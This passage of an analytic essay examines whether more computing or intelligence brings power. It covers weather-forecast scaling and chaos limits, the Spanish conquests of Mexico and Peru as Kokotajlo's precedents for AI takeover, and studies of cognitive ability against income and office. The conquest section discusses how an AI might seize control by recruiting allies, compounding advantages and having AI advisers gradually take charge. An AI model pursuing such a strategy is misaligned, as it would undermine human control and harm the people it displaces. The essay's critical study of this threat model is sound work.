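where $Y$ is performance, $C$ is computing power and $b$ is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
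|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The oil figure allows for the fact that the easy wells run out. The protein figure rests on only five programs.

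The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The average error in its forecasts of daily high and low temperatures made three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Its computing power grew by about 48% a year, or tenfold roughly every six years, and the error fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit (about 0.2 °C) with each tenfold increase. In all five fields, performance improved steadily as computing power grew exponentially, much as chess engines gain a limited number of points from each doubling of thinking time.

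Forecasting one day further ahead added about half a degree of error in 2017, according to the regressions for different days. Ten times the computing power therefore extended forecasts by roughly 16 hours at the same accuracy. With computing power growing 48% a year, the gain over a decade is a little more than a day, which matches forecasters' rule of thumb that forecasts improve by one day per decade.

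Computing explains 94% of the variation in three-day errors, but this doesn't mean it caused 94% of the improvement. Over the same decades, governments launched weather satellites, and researchers improved the equations and the methods for combining observations. Anything else that rose steadily between 1972 and 2017 would also fit the falling errors well. Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by citing tests at NOAA, where a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour is given two to see whether the forecast improves. They add that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. These are good reasons to think computing improves forecasts, but they can't show how much forecasts would have improved without it. Thompson and colleagues also credit computing with the new algorithms people wrote to use it.

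The linear trend also can't continue forever, because if each tenfold increase in computing cut the three-day forecast error by a third of a degree, nine more would bring it to zero.

### Why small errors grow

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences in its present state grow into large ones. If an analysis puts a band of warm air slightly too far north, the storm that feeds on it will form in the wrong place and disturb the winds over a wider area. While an error is small, it doubles at regular intervals, like the drift in the control-theory example. If it starts at $e_0$, doubles every $d$ days and ruins the forecast when it reaches $E$, the forecast lasts for

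$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Suppose that errors double every two days. An initial error 1,000 times smaller needs about ten more doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. An error ten times smaller adds less than a week. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, note that a study in 1966 found a doubling time of five days, while errors in two recent AI models double in about one. With a doubling time of one day, the thousandfold improvement adds only ten days.

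In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason why better measurements might not always allow longer forecasts, contrary to this formula. Small weather features change faster than large ones. A thunderstorm can grow within an hour, while a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days. Errors in small features therefore grow quickly and spread to larger ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in features 500 kilometres across take 5 days to spoil the forecast for features twice that size. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts this time to about 63% of what it was. If the observations miss features of 500 kilometres, the forecast for the larger features lasts 5 days. If they miss only features of 250 kilometres or less, it lasts another 3.15 days, and so on:

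$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

Observations that miss only features of a kilometre or less would give 13.4 days. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add about three hours.

How far ahead weather can be usefully forecast is uncertain. Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz's model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. They cite an estimate that reducing initial errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. They also cite simulations in which errors level off only after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

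Their own experiment challenges the idea of a two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google forecasting model trained on past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the initial conditions until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting point required knowing the later weather. Part of the adjustment compensated for errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting points to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Still, the forecasts matched real weather rather than a simulation, so errors in small features may disturb large ones less than Lorenz's argument implies.

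### Forecasts learned from old weather

Models like GraphCast learn from past analyses how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, then repeatedly apply what they have learned, instead of solving the equations of physics. ECMWF put its own learned model into regular service on 25 February 2025, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), and that July added a version that produces 51 alternative forecasts. ECMWF's *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that an extended version predicts waves and other conditions at sea about a day further ahead than physical models.

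*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's newest model with ECMWF's learned model over six weeks in summer 2026. Google's model had about 10% smaller errors in the upper air in the first week of the forecast. It also gave about six hours more warning than its predecessor, which Google had published little more than a year earlier. Forecasts used to gain about a day of warning per decade, or about two and a half hours per year.

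Once such a model is trained, running a forecast takes very little computing. Vonich and Hakim's procedure adjusted one starting point by running 575 forecasts of 2 to 32 days on a small version of GraphCast and tracing the errors back through each. This took about four hours on a single graphics card, or about 25 seconds per forecast. So the historical link between better forecasts and more computing no longer holds for running a forecast.

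But the learned models depend heavily on observations. WeatherNext 3 trained on ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather from 1959 onwards, along with satellite images, rain estimates and readings from thousands of weather stations. It starts each forecast from an ECMWF analysis. Physical models running on large computers produced both the reconstruction and the analysis, so even a forecast that takes little computing to run relies on a great deal of earlier computing.

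Accuracy scores also make some learned models look better than they are. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models from 11 weather institutions, found that all the learned models smoothed out features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. A model that predicts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for the storm that didn't come and once for the storm it missed, so a model trained to reduce its average error learns to blur its forecasts. Learned models also tend to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, although Google's specialised cyclone model did very well in the 2025 hurricane season.

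### Taking observations away

Researchers can measure the value of an observation by withholding it and running the forecast again. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) did this with ObsCast, a learned regional model. Hiding 30% of the surface stations made almost no difference, and hiding half made forecasts for the next 18 hours only slightly worse. ObsCast still beat the leading US physical model for short-range forecasts. Satellites, radar and the remaining stations presumably supplied much of the same information.

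Satellite instruments seem harder to replace. In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), removing any one of them generally made the analysis less accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that forecasts directly from raw observations, and separates uncertainty due to the observations from uncertainty due to the model. Removing IASI, a satellite instrument that measures infrared radiation, raised the uncertainty due to the observations by 66% to 84% over the first four days, while removing weather balloons changed it by about 1%.

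But total uncertainty hardly changed even without IASI, because observations accounted for only 13% of it after one day and 4% after ten, and the rest came from the model. This suggests that a better model would help more than another instrument, at least for this system, which is still well behind ECMWF's physical forecasts. The experiment measured the spread of the alternative forecasts rather than their error.

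McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues changed the starting point instead. Each centre ran its model for 122 dates in 2024, once from its own analysis of current conditions and once from ECMWF's. Every physical model improved with ECMWF's analysis, and the German weather service's model became as accurate as ECMWF's own. The German service's disadvantage therefore came from its analysis rather than its model. Data explains only part of the difference between the analyses, since weather services share many of their observations and ECMWF also puts a lot of skill and computing into combining them.

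Fresh data improve forecasts more directly. ECMWF's analysis is 6 to 12 hours old by the time others can use it. By adding satellite images about an hour old, WeatherNext 3 can produce a new forecast every hour instead of every six. Rasp and colleagues found that this added two to three hours of warning for rain. That is much less than the 16 hours gained from ten times the computing, but the two figures measure different things, and the hourly forecasts used satellites that were already in orbit.

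No experiment has yet measured the value of both data and computing in the same system. The result would also depend on the model, since *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) found that four learned models responded differently to the same added observations. The withholding experiments remove one source and keep the rest, so they provide little evidence about the value of observation as a whole. Without any observations of today's weather, even a forecaster with the largest computer in the world could do little better than predict the average for the time of year.

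### Do limits on prediction limit intelligence?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty grows as one predicts further ahead, until more computing no longer helps. Good decisions depend on predicting their results, so he concluded that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepts that forecasting has limits but argues that nothing shows humans are close to them. In a large tournament on world events, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information, so in this case skill mattered more than access to secrets. Sotala also argues that an AI would not need one long plan that covers everything, because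 it could respond to each new situation better than its opponents, as a chess player does.

The tournament evidence is good for questions that resolve within about a year. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, and Sotala cites research which found that experts could not. But if there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, it also applies to an AI's rivals, and the AI could still forecast better than they do within that limit.

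Gwern Branwen makes a similar point in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to the related argument that many problems get harder so steeply that extra computing hardly matters. Branwen argues that small advantages can decide contests and build up over time. A chess program that wins 94% of its games against the world's best player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Six hours of extra warning would likewise be worth a lot to an electricity trader whose competitors didn't have it. The same warning wouldn't help anyone stop a hurricane, though a town could use the time to evacuate.

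Gwern also points out that an agent can sometimes change a problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow white lines painted on the floor. The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed a grander version of this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on weather prediction around 1950. According to Dyson, von Neumann said that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones, though the exact wording is uncertain. Control would be possible because a small push can have a large effect on an unstable system.

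To bring rain three weeks later with a single push, an agent would need a three-week forecast to choose the right push, and chaos makes such forecasts very difficult. It could instead use short forecasts, pushing repeatedly and correcting its mistakes. The data-rate theorem implies that it would then need a steady supply of observations. It would also need machinery strong enough to move the atmosphere. Controlling something smaller is usually easier. For example, a grower who can't predict a frost three weeks ahead can heat a greenhouse.

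## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru

An agent with few resources of its own may be able to use other people's by winning their loyalty. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and in 1521 he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in Peru with 168 soldiers and took its ruler prisoner. Some writers on AI risk treat these conquests as precedents. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites them as evidence that fairly small advantages in technology and planning can let one group dominate another.

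### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI might take control of huge regions without godlike technology, as the conquistadors did. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought each other. Their weapons were better than their opponents' but far from unbeatable. Kokotajlo stresses that he is not a historian.

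In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a largely diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades people to obey. Each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle, and people join the side they expect others to join. He argues against the view that an AI starting in a laboratory with hardly any money would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

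A simple sum shows how a modest advantage could have a very large effect. Suppose each campaign multiplies an army by a factor $r$, so that $F_0$ soldiers become

$$F_n = F_0\, r^n$$

after $n$ campaigns. Going from 300 soldiers to 75,000, roughly the growth of the army around Cortés, takes 8 campaigns if $r$ is 2 and 31 if $r$ is 1.2. If $r$ is 0.9, the army shrinks away. What matters most is whether the advantage keeps $r$ above 1. After that, the final size depends mainly on how many people there are to recruit. The sum assumes that recruits obey whoever recruited them, which turns out to be doubtful in Mexico.

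Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro, guessed that there was a third example from the same period, and found the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. In 1506 Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He took several of these ports, including Goa in India and Malacca on the Malay Peninsula, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents knew gunpowder well and sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had local allies and somewhat better ships, armour and guns, but that neither plague nor civil war helped him.

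Of the three examples, Albuquerque therefore best supports the claim that a modest advantage can be enough. But he had more support from home than the other two, and he wanted ports, which a fleet can attack and supply without controlling the country behind them. Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. That year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and one of the main trade routes stayed open.

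Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. He also finds it unlikely that one corner of Europe produced three military geniuses at once. He guesses that the conquistadors had learned strategy and diplomacy from earlier conquests. The Spanish had taken the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

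### The campaign in Mexico

The table combines estimates from historians and other accounts. They are rough because, as HistoryNet points out, the conquistadors' own reports disagree and exaggerate.

| Stage | Spaniards | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, spring 1519 | 450–500 | none at first |
| March inland, August 1519 | about 300 | 40–50 warriors, 200 porters |
| Entry into Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | 250–500 | many hundreds to a few thousand |
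| Return to the city, June 1520 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000–12,000 |
| After the expulsion, July 1520 | under 500 to 600 | about 800 |
| Siege, May 1521 | 900–1,300 | 50,000–200,000 |

According to the University of Idaho, the landing party also included 200 to 300 enslaved Cubans and Africans, and the empire had about 5 million people. About 200,000 people, the Mexica, lived in Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake. The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, had not authorised Cortés to conquer anything. Cortés founded a town at Veracruz anyway, left a third of his men there and marched inland.

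In September 1519 Cortés reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that was losing a long war with the Aztecs. Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, recounts that Cortés lost more than 45 men and nearly all his food in three weeks of fighting there. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed the expedition if they had kept fighting, but they formed an alliance with it instead, and Hassig is sure that they initiated it. In October the Spaniards massacred the king of nearby Cholula and hundreds of his nobles. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted this too, both to test Cortés's loyalty and to win back a city that had once been their ally.

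The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan on 8 November. According to HistoryNet, 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors, porters, guides and cooks came with them. Cortés later claimed that he arrested Moctezuma within a week and governed through him for months, and Hassig accepts his account. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) argues that the arrest came only in April 1520. Until then the Spaniards relied on the city for every meal, and Cortés sent no word of his supposed success. He also had a motive to invent an early surrender, because the Spanish king could lawfully annex only territories that submitted willingly or lost a just war.

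That April, Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger army to arrest Cortés. Cortés hurried to the coast with 266 men and won, mainly through bribes and treachery. Most of Narváez's soldiers then joined him. Meanwhile, the 80 Spaniards Cortés had left in the capital massacred unarmed Mexica at a religious festival, and the city rebelled. Cortés returned in June with about 1,300 Spaniards, ran short of food and gunpowder, and fled the city on the night of 30 June. Hassig puts the Spanish losses at more than 860, while Townsend puts them at 400 to 600, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. The survivors had lost all their cannon, but they reached Tlaxcala, which renewed its alliance with them.

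In October 1520 smallpox, which had arrived with Narváez's expedition, spread through the Valley of Mexico. It killed about 40% of the population of central Mexico within a year. Moctezuma had died during the Spaniards' flight, and in early December the disease killed his successor, Cuitlahua. When the Spaniards and their allies returned to the valley, they still lost battles at three large towns between January and April 1521.

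Cortés had 13 brigantines (small warships) built to control the lake. Tlaxcalans cut the timber, and a column of about 30,000 people, only 215 of them Spanish, carried the parts some 60 miles across the mountains. At Tetzcoco, a city by the lake, 8,000 to 10,000 local workers a day then spent 50 days digging a canal nearly two miles long. The assault began on 22 May. Three armies, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies, advanced along the causeways while the ships held off canoes and cut the city's supplies. On 13 August a brigantine captured the last ruler, Cuauhtemoc, as he tried to escape.

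### Peru

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec empire, but it was in worse condition when Pizarro arrived. An epidemic had spread through it, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa agreed to meet the Spaniards at Cajamarca because Pizarro said he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and seized him. The large Inca army nearby did not attack, perhaps because doing so would have endangered him.

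For about eight months Atahualpa gave orders from captivity and his officials carried them out. The Spaniards then killed him, allied with some Inca leaders, took the capital, Cuzco, and installed a new ruler, Manco Inca. Manco rebelled in 1536, and his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards fought among themselves for years and did not control the whole region until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

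Historians know less about Peru than about Mexico. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent histories, including R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*. Covey warns that few people at the time recorded the end of Inca rule and that most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who had not taken part. He gives less weight to technology and disease than the biologist Jared Diamond did in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Covey describes Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, and he emphasises that many Andean soldiers fought alongside the Spaniards.

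### Steel, horses and ships

Townsend considers technology decisive if it includes ships and printing presses as well as weapons. Spanish crossbow bolts and bullets went through the Mexica's cotton armour, and steel protected the Spaniards from most Mexica arrows. Three horses could be enough to turn a desperate fight into a rout of the enemy. In the final campaign, Cortés fought many battles over several weeks before he lost his first man.

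Kokotajlo rates the weapons lower, because guns took up to two minutes to reload and many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Terrain partly explains the disagreement. The Spaniards were very hard to beat on open ground, but by Hassig's figures about two-thirds of them were lost in a single retreat from a city of canals and causeways.

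Hassig's explanation of the alliance shows why such a small force was worth having. Armies in central Mexico fought in packed formations with similar weapons, so neither side could easily break the other's line. The Spaniards could break it but were too few to exploit the gap, which the Tlaxcalans had the numbers to do. Before they joined forces, the Tlaxcalans were losing their war and the Spaniards were close to starving. Assigning each army a fixed strength and adding the two together would miss most of the alliance's value.

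The brigantines also depended on both Spanish and local contributions. A Spanish shipbuilder designed them, and their sails and ironwork came from the ships that Cortés had scuttled at Veracruz. Local people supplied the timber and most of the labour. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* says that the Mexica had learned to counter many of the Spaniards' military advantages but were not prepared for these ships.

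### Faster decisions or more options

Townsend finds little evidence for the old explanation that Tenochtitlan fell because the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods and could not decide what to do. Cortés never claimed in his letters that anyone had mistaken him for a god, and the story that the god Quetzalcoatl would return from the east seems to date from after the conquest. She also rejects the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's claim that the Mexica were bad at improvising.

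Moctezuma had kept watch on the coast since the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. He sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and messengers reported to him constantly as Cortés marched inland. Townsend thinks he had a good reason not to fight near the capital: unless he won quickly and without heavy losses, the cities under his rule would see that he was weak and revolt.

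His people also adapted quickly. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two brigantines into shallow water. When they captured a cannon, they sank it in the lake because they had no powder and no one who could fire it. If they had thought faster, they might have found a few more tactics, but they still would not have had gunpowder or horses in time.

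There is also little sign that the Spaniards won by thinking faster. Nearly eleven months passed between their expulsion from Tenochtitlan and the siege, and they spent much of that time gathering allies, felling trees and waiting for supplies from overseas. The march against Narváez and the ambush at Cajamarca did require quick decisions. But the ambush worked because Atahualpa didn't expect it, and he could still have walked into it with another week to think.

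Most Aztec soldiers were farmers, so large armies could assemble only between December and April, after the harvest. Cortés's small force was full-time and could fight in any season, and Hassig argues that it fought mainly outside those months until the end of 1520. This was partly luck, since Cortés landed just after the Aztec campaign season ended. He lost the advantage once he needed tens of thousands of allies, who had their own fields to farm. Hassig admits that his theory does not explain very well why the final assault began in late May.

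Knowledge of earlier wars probably helped the Spanish. In 1502 a Spanish general had carried ships overland to attack the Italian city of Taranto from its weaker side, and two of his veterans were with Cortés. The Mexica had no experience of overseas invaders. Moctezuma asked priests from across his empire to search their records for an explanation of the strangers, and they found almost nothing. In the summer of 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures in Brussels.

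Townsend credits printing with much of this difference in knowledge. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk objected that Pizarro couldn't read and that the Aztecs also had writing. Pizarro was living in the Americas when Cortés took Mexico, so he could have heard about it in conversation. Printing probably did more to bring people and money across the Atlantic than to teach any one commander how to capture a ruler.

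### Disease

Smallpox cannot explain Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala, his entry into the Aztec capital or his defeat of Narváez, because the epidemic came after he had fled the city. Kokotajlo pointed out this timing when readers of his essay objected that disease, rather than weapons or cunning, had defeated the Aztecs. He took it from Charles Mann's book *1493*, which one of those readers had recommended, and Hassig gives the same order of events.

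Smallpox later helped the Spaniards by killing Cuitlahua within months of his taking power, when he needed to reassert control over the cities that paid tribute to him. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* adds that many people took the disease as a sign that the gods favoured the invaders. But it also killed the Spaniards' allies, and the ratio between two armies does not change if each loses 40% of its men.

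Disease may have had its largest effect after the victory. Kokotajlo suggests that it could have helped the Spaniards turn on their allies and dominate the region, and that later epidemics left too few people to hold back the settlers. In Peru, disease struck before the conquest and may have helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

### Whose war was it?

Dyck calls it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires, because the question leaves out most of the people who fought. Hassig estimates that Spaniards made up at most 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, and Indigenous leaders probably commanded whenever large forces were involved. The historian Stefan Rinke, in a book Dyck reviews, treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war between Mesoamerican peoples. Ixtlilxochitl, one of the Spaniards' most useful allies, claimed the throne of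 Tetzcoco and had his own reasons to want the Aztec rulers gone.

This is a serious problem for the calculation that turned 300 soldiers into 75,000, because most of the 75,000 were pursuing their own aims. For a time, the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés at least as much as he was using them. Townsend stresses fear more than Hassig does. Cortés burned villages until their leaders sued for peace, and she thinks the Tlaxcalans could not risk having a second powerful enemy. In both accounts, people took the Spaniards seriously because of their weapons.

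Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial. He asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and won, and answers that cunning was part of the reason but that it was "mostly other things". Ships seem a better explanation than cunning, because they kept bringing more Spaniards after 1521, while epidemics kept reducing the number of people who might have resisted them.

Capturing rulers let the Spaniards use existing institutions instead of building their own. This worked best in Peru, where officials kept obeying the captive emperor. In Mexico, Moctezuma's appeals for calm failed to stop the revolt, and the city chose a new ruler. A captive ruler is useful only as long as people would rather obey him than replace him. The Spaniards continued to rely on existing institutions after the conquest. They left many local rulers in place and collected tribute and labour through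 the old systems, which took far fewer people than building a new government.

### Failures and reinforcements

Three successes are weak evidence of how often such expeditions succeed. When asked about failed conquistadors at his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that there were no other empires there as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. But he looked for his third example only among successes, so his search could not show how many similar attempts had failed.

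Steel and experience were not enough on their own for a conquest to succeed. Pedro de Alvarado had led the massacre in Tenochtitlan and knew Cortés's methods as well as anyone. In 1534 he tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire. W. George Lovell's *Death in the Snow*, also among the books Dyck reviews, describes how Alvarado led his party through the snowbound Andes, where many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come with him died, and found that another Spaniard had got there first. Narváez lost to Cortés despite having a larger army and the same technology. Cortés himself would count as a failure if his story had ended in July 1520.

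Cortés recovered partly because help came by sea. According to Townsend, seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Cortés had fewer than 500 Spaniards after the expulsion and just over 900 when he counted them in April 1521, so nearly half were newcomers. Although these reinforcements mattered to Cortés, Kokotajlo writes that the conquests were more or less complete without support from home, since Spain never committed more than a small part of its strength.

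The ships also affected the allies' decisions. During the siege the Mexica captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards, and many of the allies left. The usual explanation is that they returned because Mexica priests had predicted victory within eight days and were wrong. Townsend points out that in Cortés's account they came back just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. If she is right, the allies were considering what might still arrive from across the ocean as well as the few hundred Spaniards already there.

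### Starting with few resources

The conquests are good evidence that an agent's starting resources don't set an upper limit on what it can achieve. A chess player who gives odds never gets the missing pieces back, but Cortés ended up alongside an army more than a hundred times the size of the one he landed with. He had few soldiers at the start, but he also had access to Spanish ships, horses and gunpowder. And he arrived in the middle of other people's wars with something that one side badly wanted.

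The conquests gave Spain much more lasting power than they gave the men who led them. Velázquez had the authority to stop Cortés, but the soldiers he sent took bribes. The Spanish crown was harder to defy. It removed Cortés as governor in 1526, and in 1535 a viceroy arrived to rule in the king's name. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Albuquerque lost his post to rivals at court.

Kokotajlo suggests imagining an AI takeover as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually end up in charge. The advisers might contribute something as ordinary as a rifle that fires only when it is pointing at its target. For the comparison with Cortés to hold, an AI would need to offer its partners something they couldn't get elsewhere. The Mexica had no other supplier of horses and cannon, but a government facing a hostile AI might be able to use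 a different AI. Moctezuma also had no outside power to help him. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay, asking why small groups so rarely take over countries today, suggested that international law or a leading power might punish the attempt.

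## People in power: mental ability against office and money

Cortés and Pizarro are poor evidence about mental ability, because nobody tested them and they are only two people. Stalin, whom Patel used to argue that intelligence and power are different things, is poor evidence for the same reasons. Better evidence comes from studies of large groups of workers, politicians and company heads who took ability tests early in life. Most of these studies measure how well people solve problems rather than how fast they think. They also mostly measure success in money, which is only one of the things people want.

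### Test scores, income and wealth

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) combined 31 studies covering 58,758 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence test scores and income, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. At 0.20, someone who scores higher than 84% of people would be expected to earn more than about 58% of them. Parents' income predicts a person's income equally well. Test scores predict education (0.56) and occupation (0.43) much better than income. They hardly predict success in negotiation (0.07), although that figure comes from only 862 people.

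Able people may earn more because they do their jobs better. People from comfortable homes may also do better both on tests and at work. A high score may itself be partly a form of access, since colleges and some employers use scores to decide whom to admit or hire. Strenze reports that scores still predict success after researchers allow for parents' education, occupation and income, and that this background still matters after they allow for scores. Hardly anyone has measured how much of the link between scores and success comes from colleges and employers selecting people by score.

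The link with wealth is even weaker. *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year among Americans in their forties, but that IQ had no clear relationship with wealth. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that 11% of people with an IQ above 125 occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky suspects that high scorers save less of what they earn.

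Wealth also comes from parents. In *Poor Little Rich Kids?*, Black, Devereux and colleagues studied Swedish adoptees to separate what parents pass on biologically from what they pass on through money and upbringing. They conclude that greater talent is not the main reason children of wealthy parents become wealthy.

### How able are people at the top?

Sweden required military service for decades, and the army tested nearly every man's reasoning at about age 18. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

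Early luck could produce this pattern if each success makes the next one more likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model of this process by the researchers Denrell and Liu. The most skilled people already succeed nearly every time, so early luck adds little to their results. But it can take moderately skilled people to the very top, and there are far more of them.

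Finland doesn't show the plateau seen in Sweden. Terviö (2023), in a preliminary note titled *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar army tests and found that average scores rose faster near the top of the earnings range. Terviö could not explain the difference. The two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. Until someone explains the difference, the plateau is probably best treated as a result about Sweden. But even in Finland, the top 1% of earners averaged only the 80th percentile on the cognitive test.

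Company heads and politicians are similar. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 became chief executives (CEOs). Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same kind of army scores for Swedish politicians. The table gives their averages and the Swedish wage result as approximate percentiles, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

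| Group | Typical cognitive score | Percentile (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish mayors | 0.68 standard deviations above average | 75th |
| Swedish members of parliament | 0.84 standard deviations above average | 80th |
| Finnish top 1% of earners | average percentile | 80th |
| CEOs of large Swedish companies | median in the top 17% | 83rd |
| Swedes earning over €60,000 | 1 standard deviation above average | 84th |

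These people are clearly more able than average, but many others are as able. Adams and colleagues also looked at height and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The rating predicted who became a CEO better than the cognitive score did. The median large-company CEO was in the top 5% on all three traits combined, compared with the top 0.1% for income. More than 100 times as many men in management had a better combination of traits but did not get such a job. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company CEOs received.

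People with the same ability can also earn different amounts in different positions. Mayors had the same scores as CEOs of companies with 25 to 250 employees, but earned substantially less. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of any profession Dal Bó and colleagues compared.

Still, ability does seem to help people win office. Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish politicians with their brothers. The gap in cognitive scores between them was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the general population, so family background can't explain most of the politicians' advantage. Elected councillors' fathers also had incomes much like everyone else's. Comparing brothers is close to what Hanson's approach requires, which is a comparison of people who start in similar positions but differ in skill. Sweden may be unusually favourable to able outsiders, though, because parties pay for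 most campaigning and candidates need little money.

### Reaction times

Psychologists measure mental speed with simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on or pressing whichever of four buttons matches a number on a screen. Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford tested 900 people in their mid-fifties in the west of Scotland. Intelligence scores correlated with reaction time at −0.31 in the one-button task and −0.49 in the four-button task, so people with higher scores tended to react faster. Across 172 studies, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon found a weaker average correlation, about 0.24, between intelligence and various measures of mental speed.

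Few studies have examined how reaction times relate to income or office. If quick reactions raise income only through whatever intelligence tests measure, the correlation between speed and income would be about 0.1 (0.49 × 0.20), even with the stronger Scottish figure.

In a study of 650 people, Michael Schirner and colleagues found that those with higher intelligence scores answered easy questions faster but took longer over hard ones, and made fewer mistakes. People react fastest at around 20, but most national leaders are over 50. Older people have had longer to gain knowledge, money and allies, which evidently make up for their slower reactions. Mischa von Krause and colleagues, who analysed the responses of about 1.2 million people, attribute much of the slowing before the age of 60 to greater caution and slower movements rather than slower thought.

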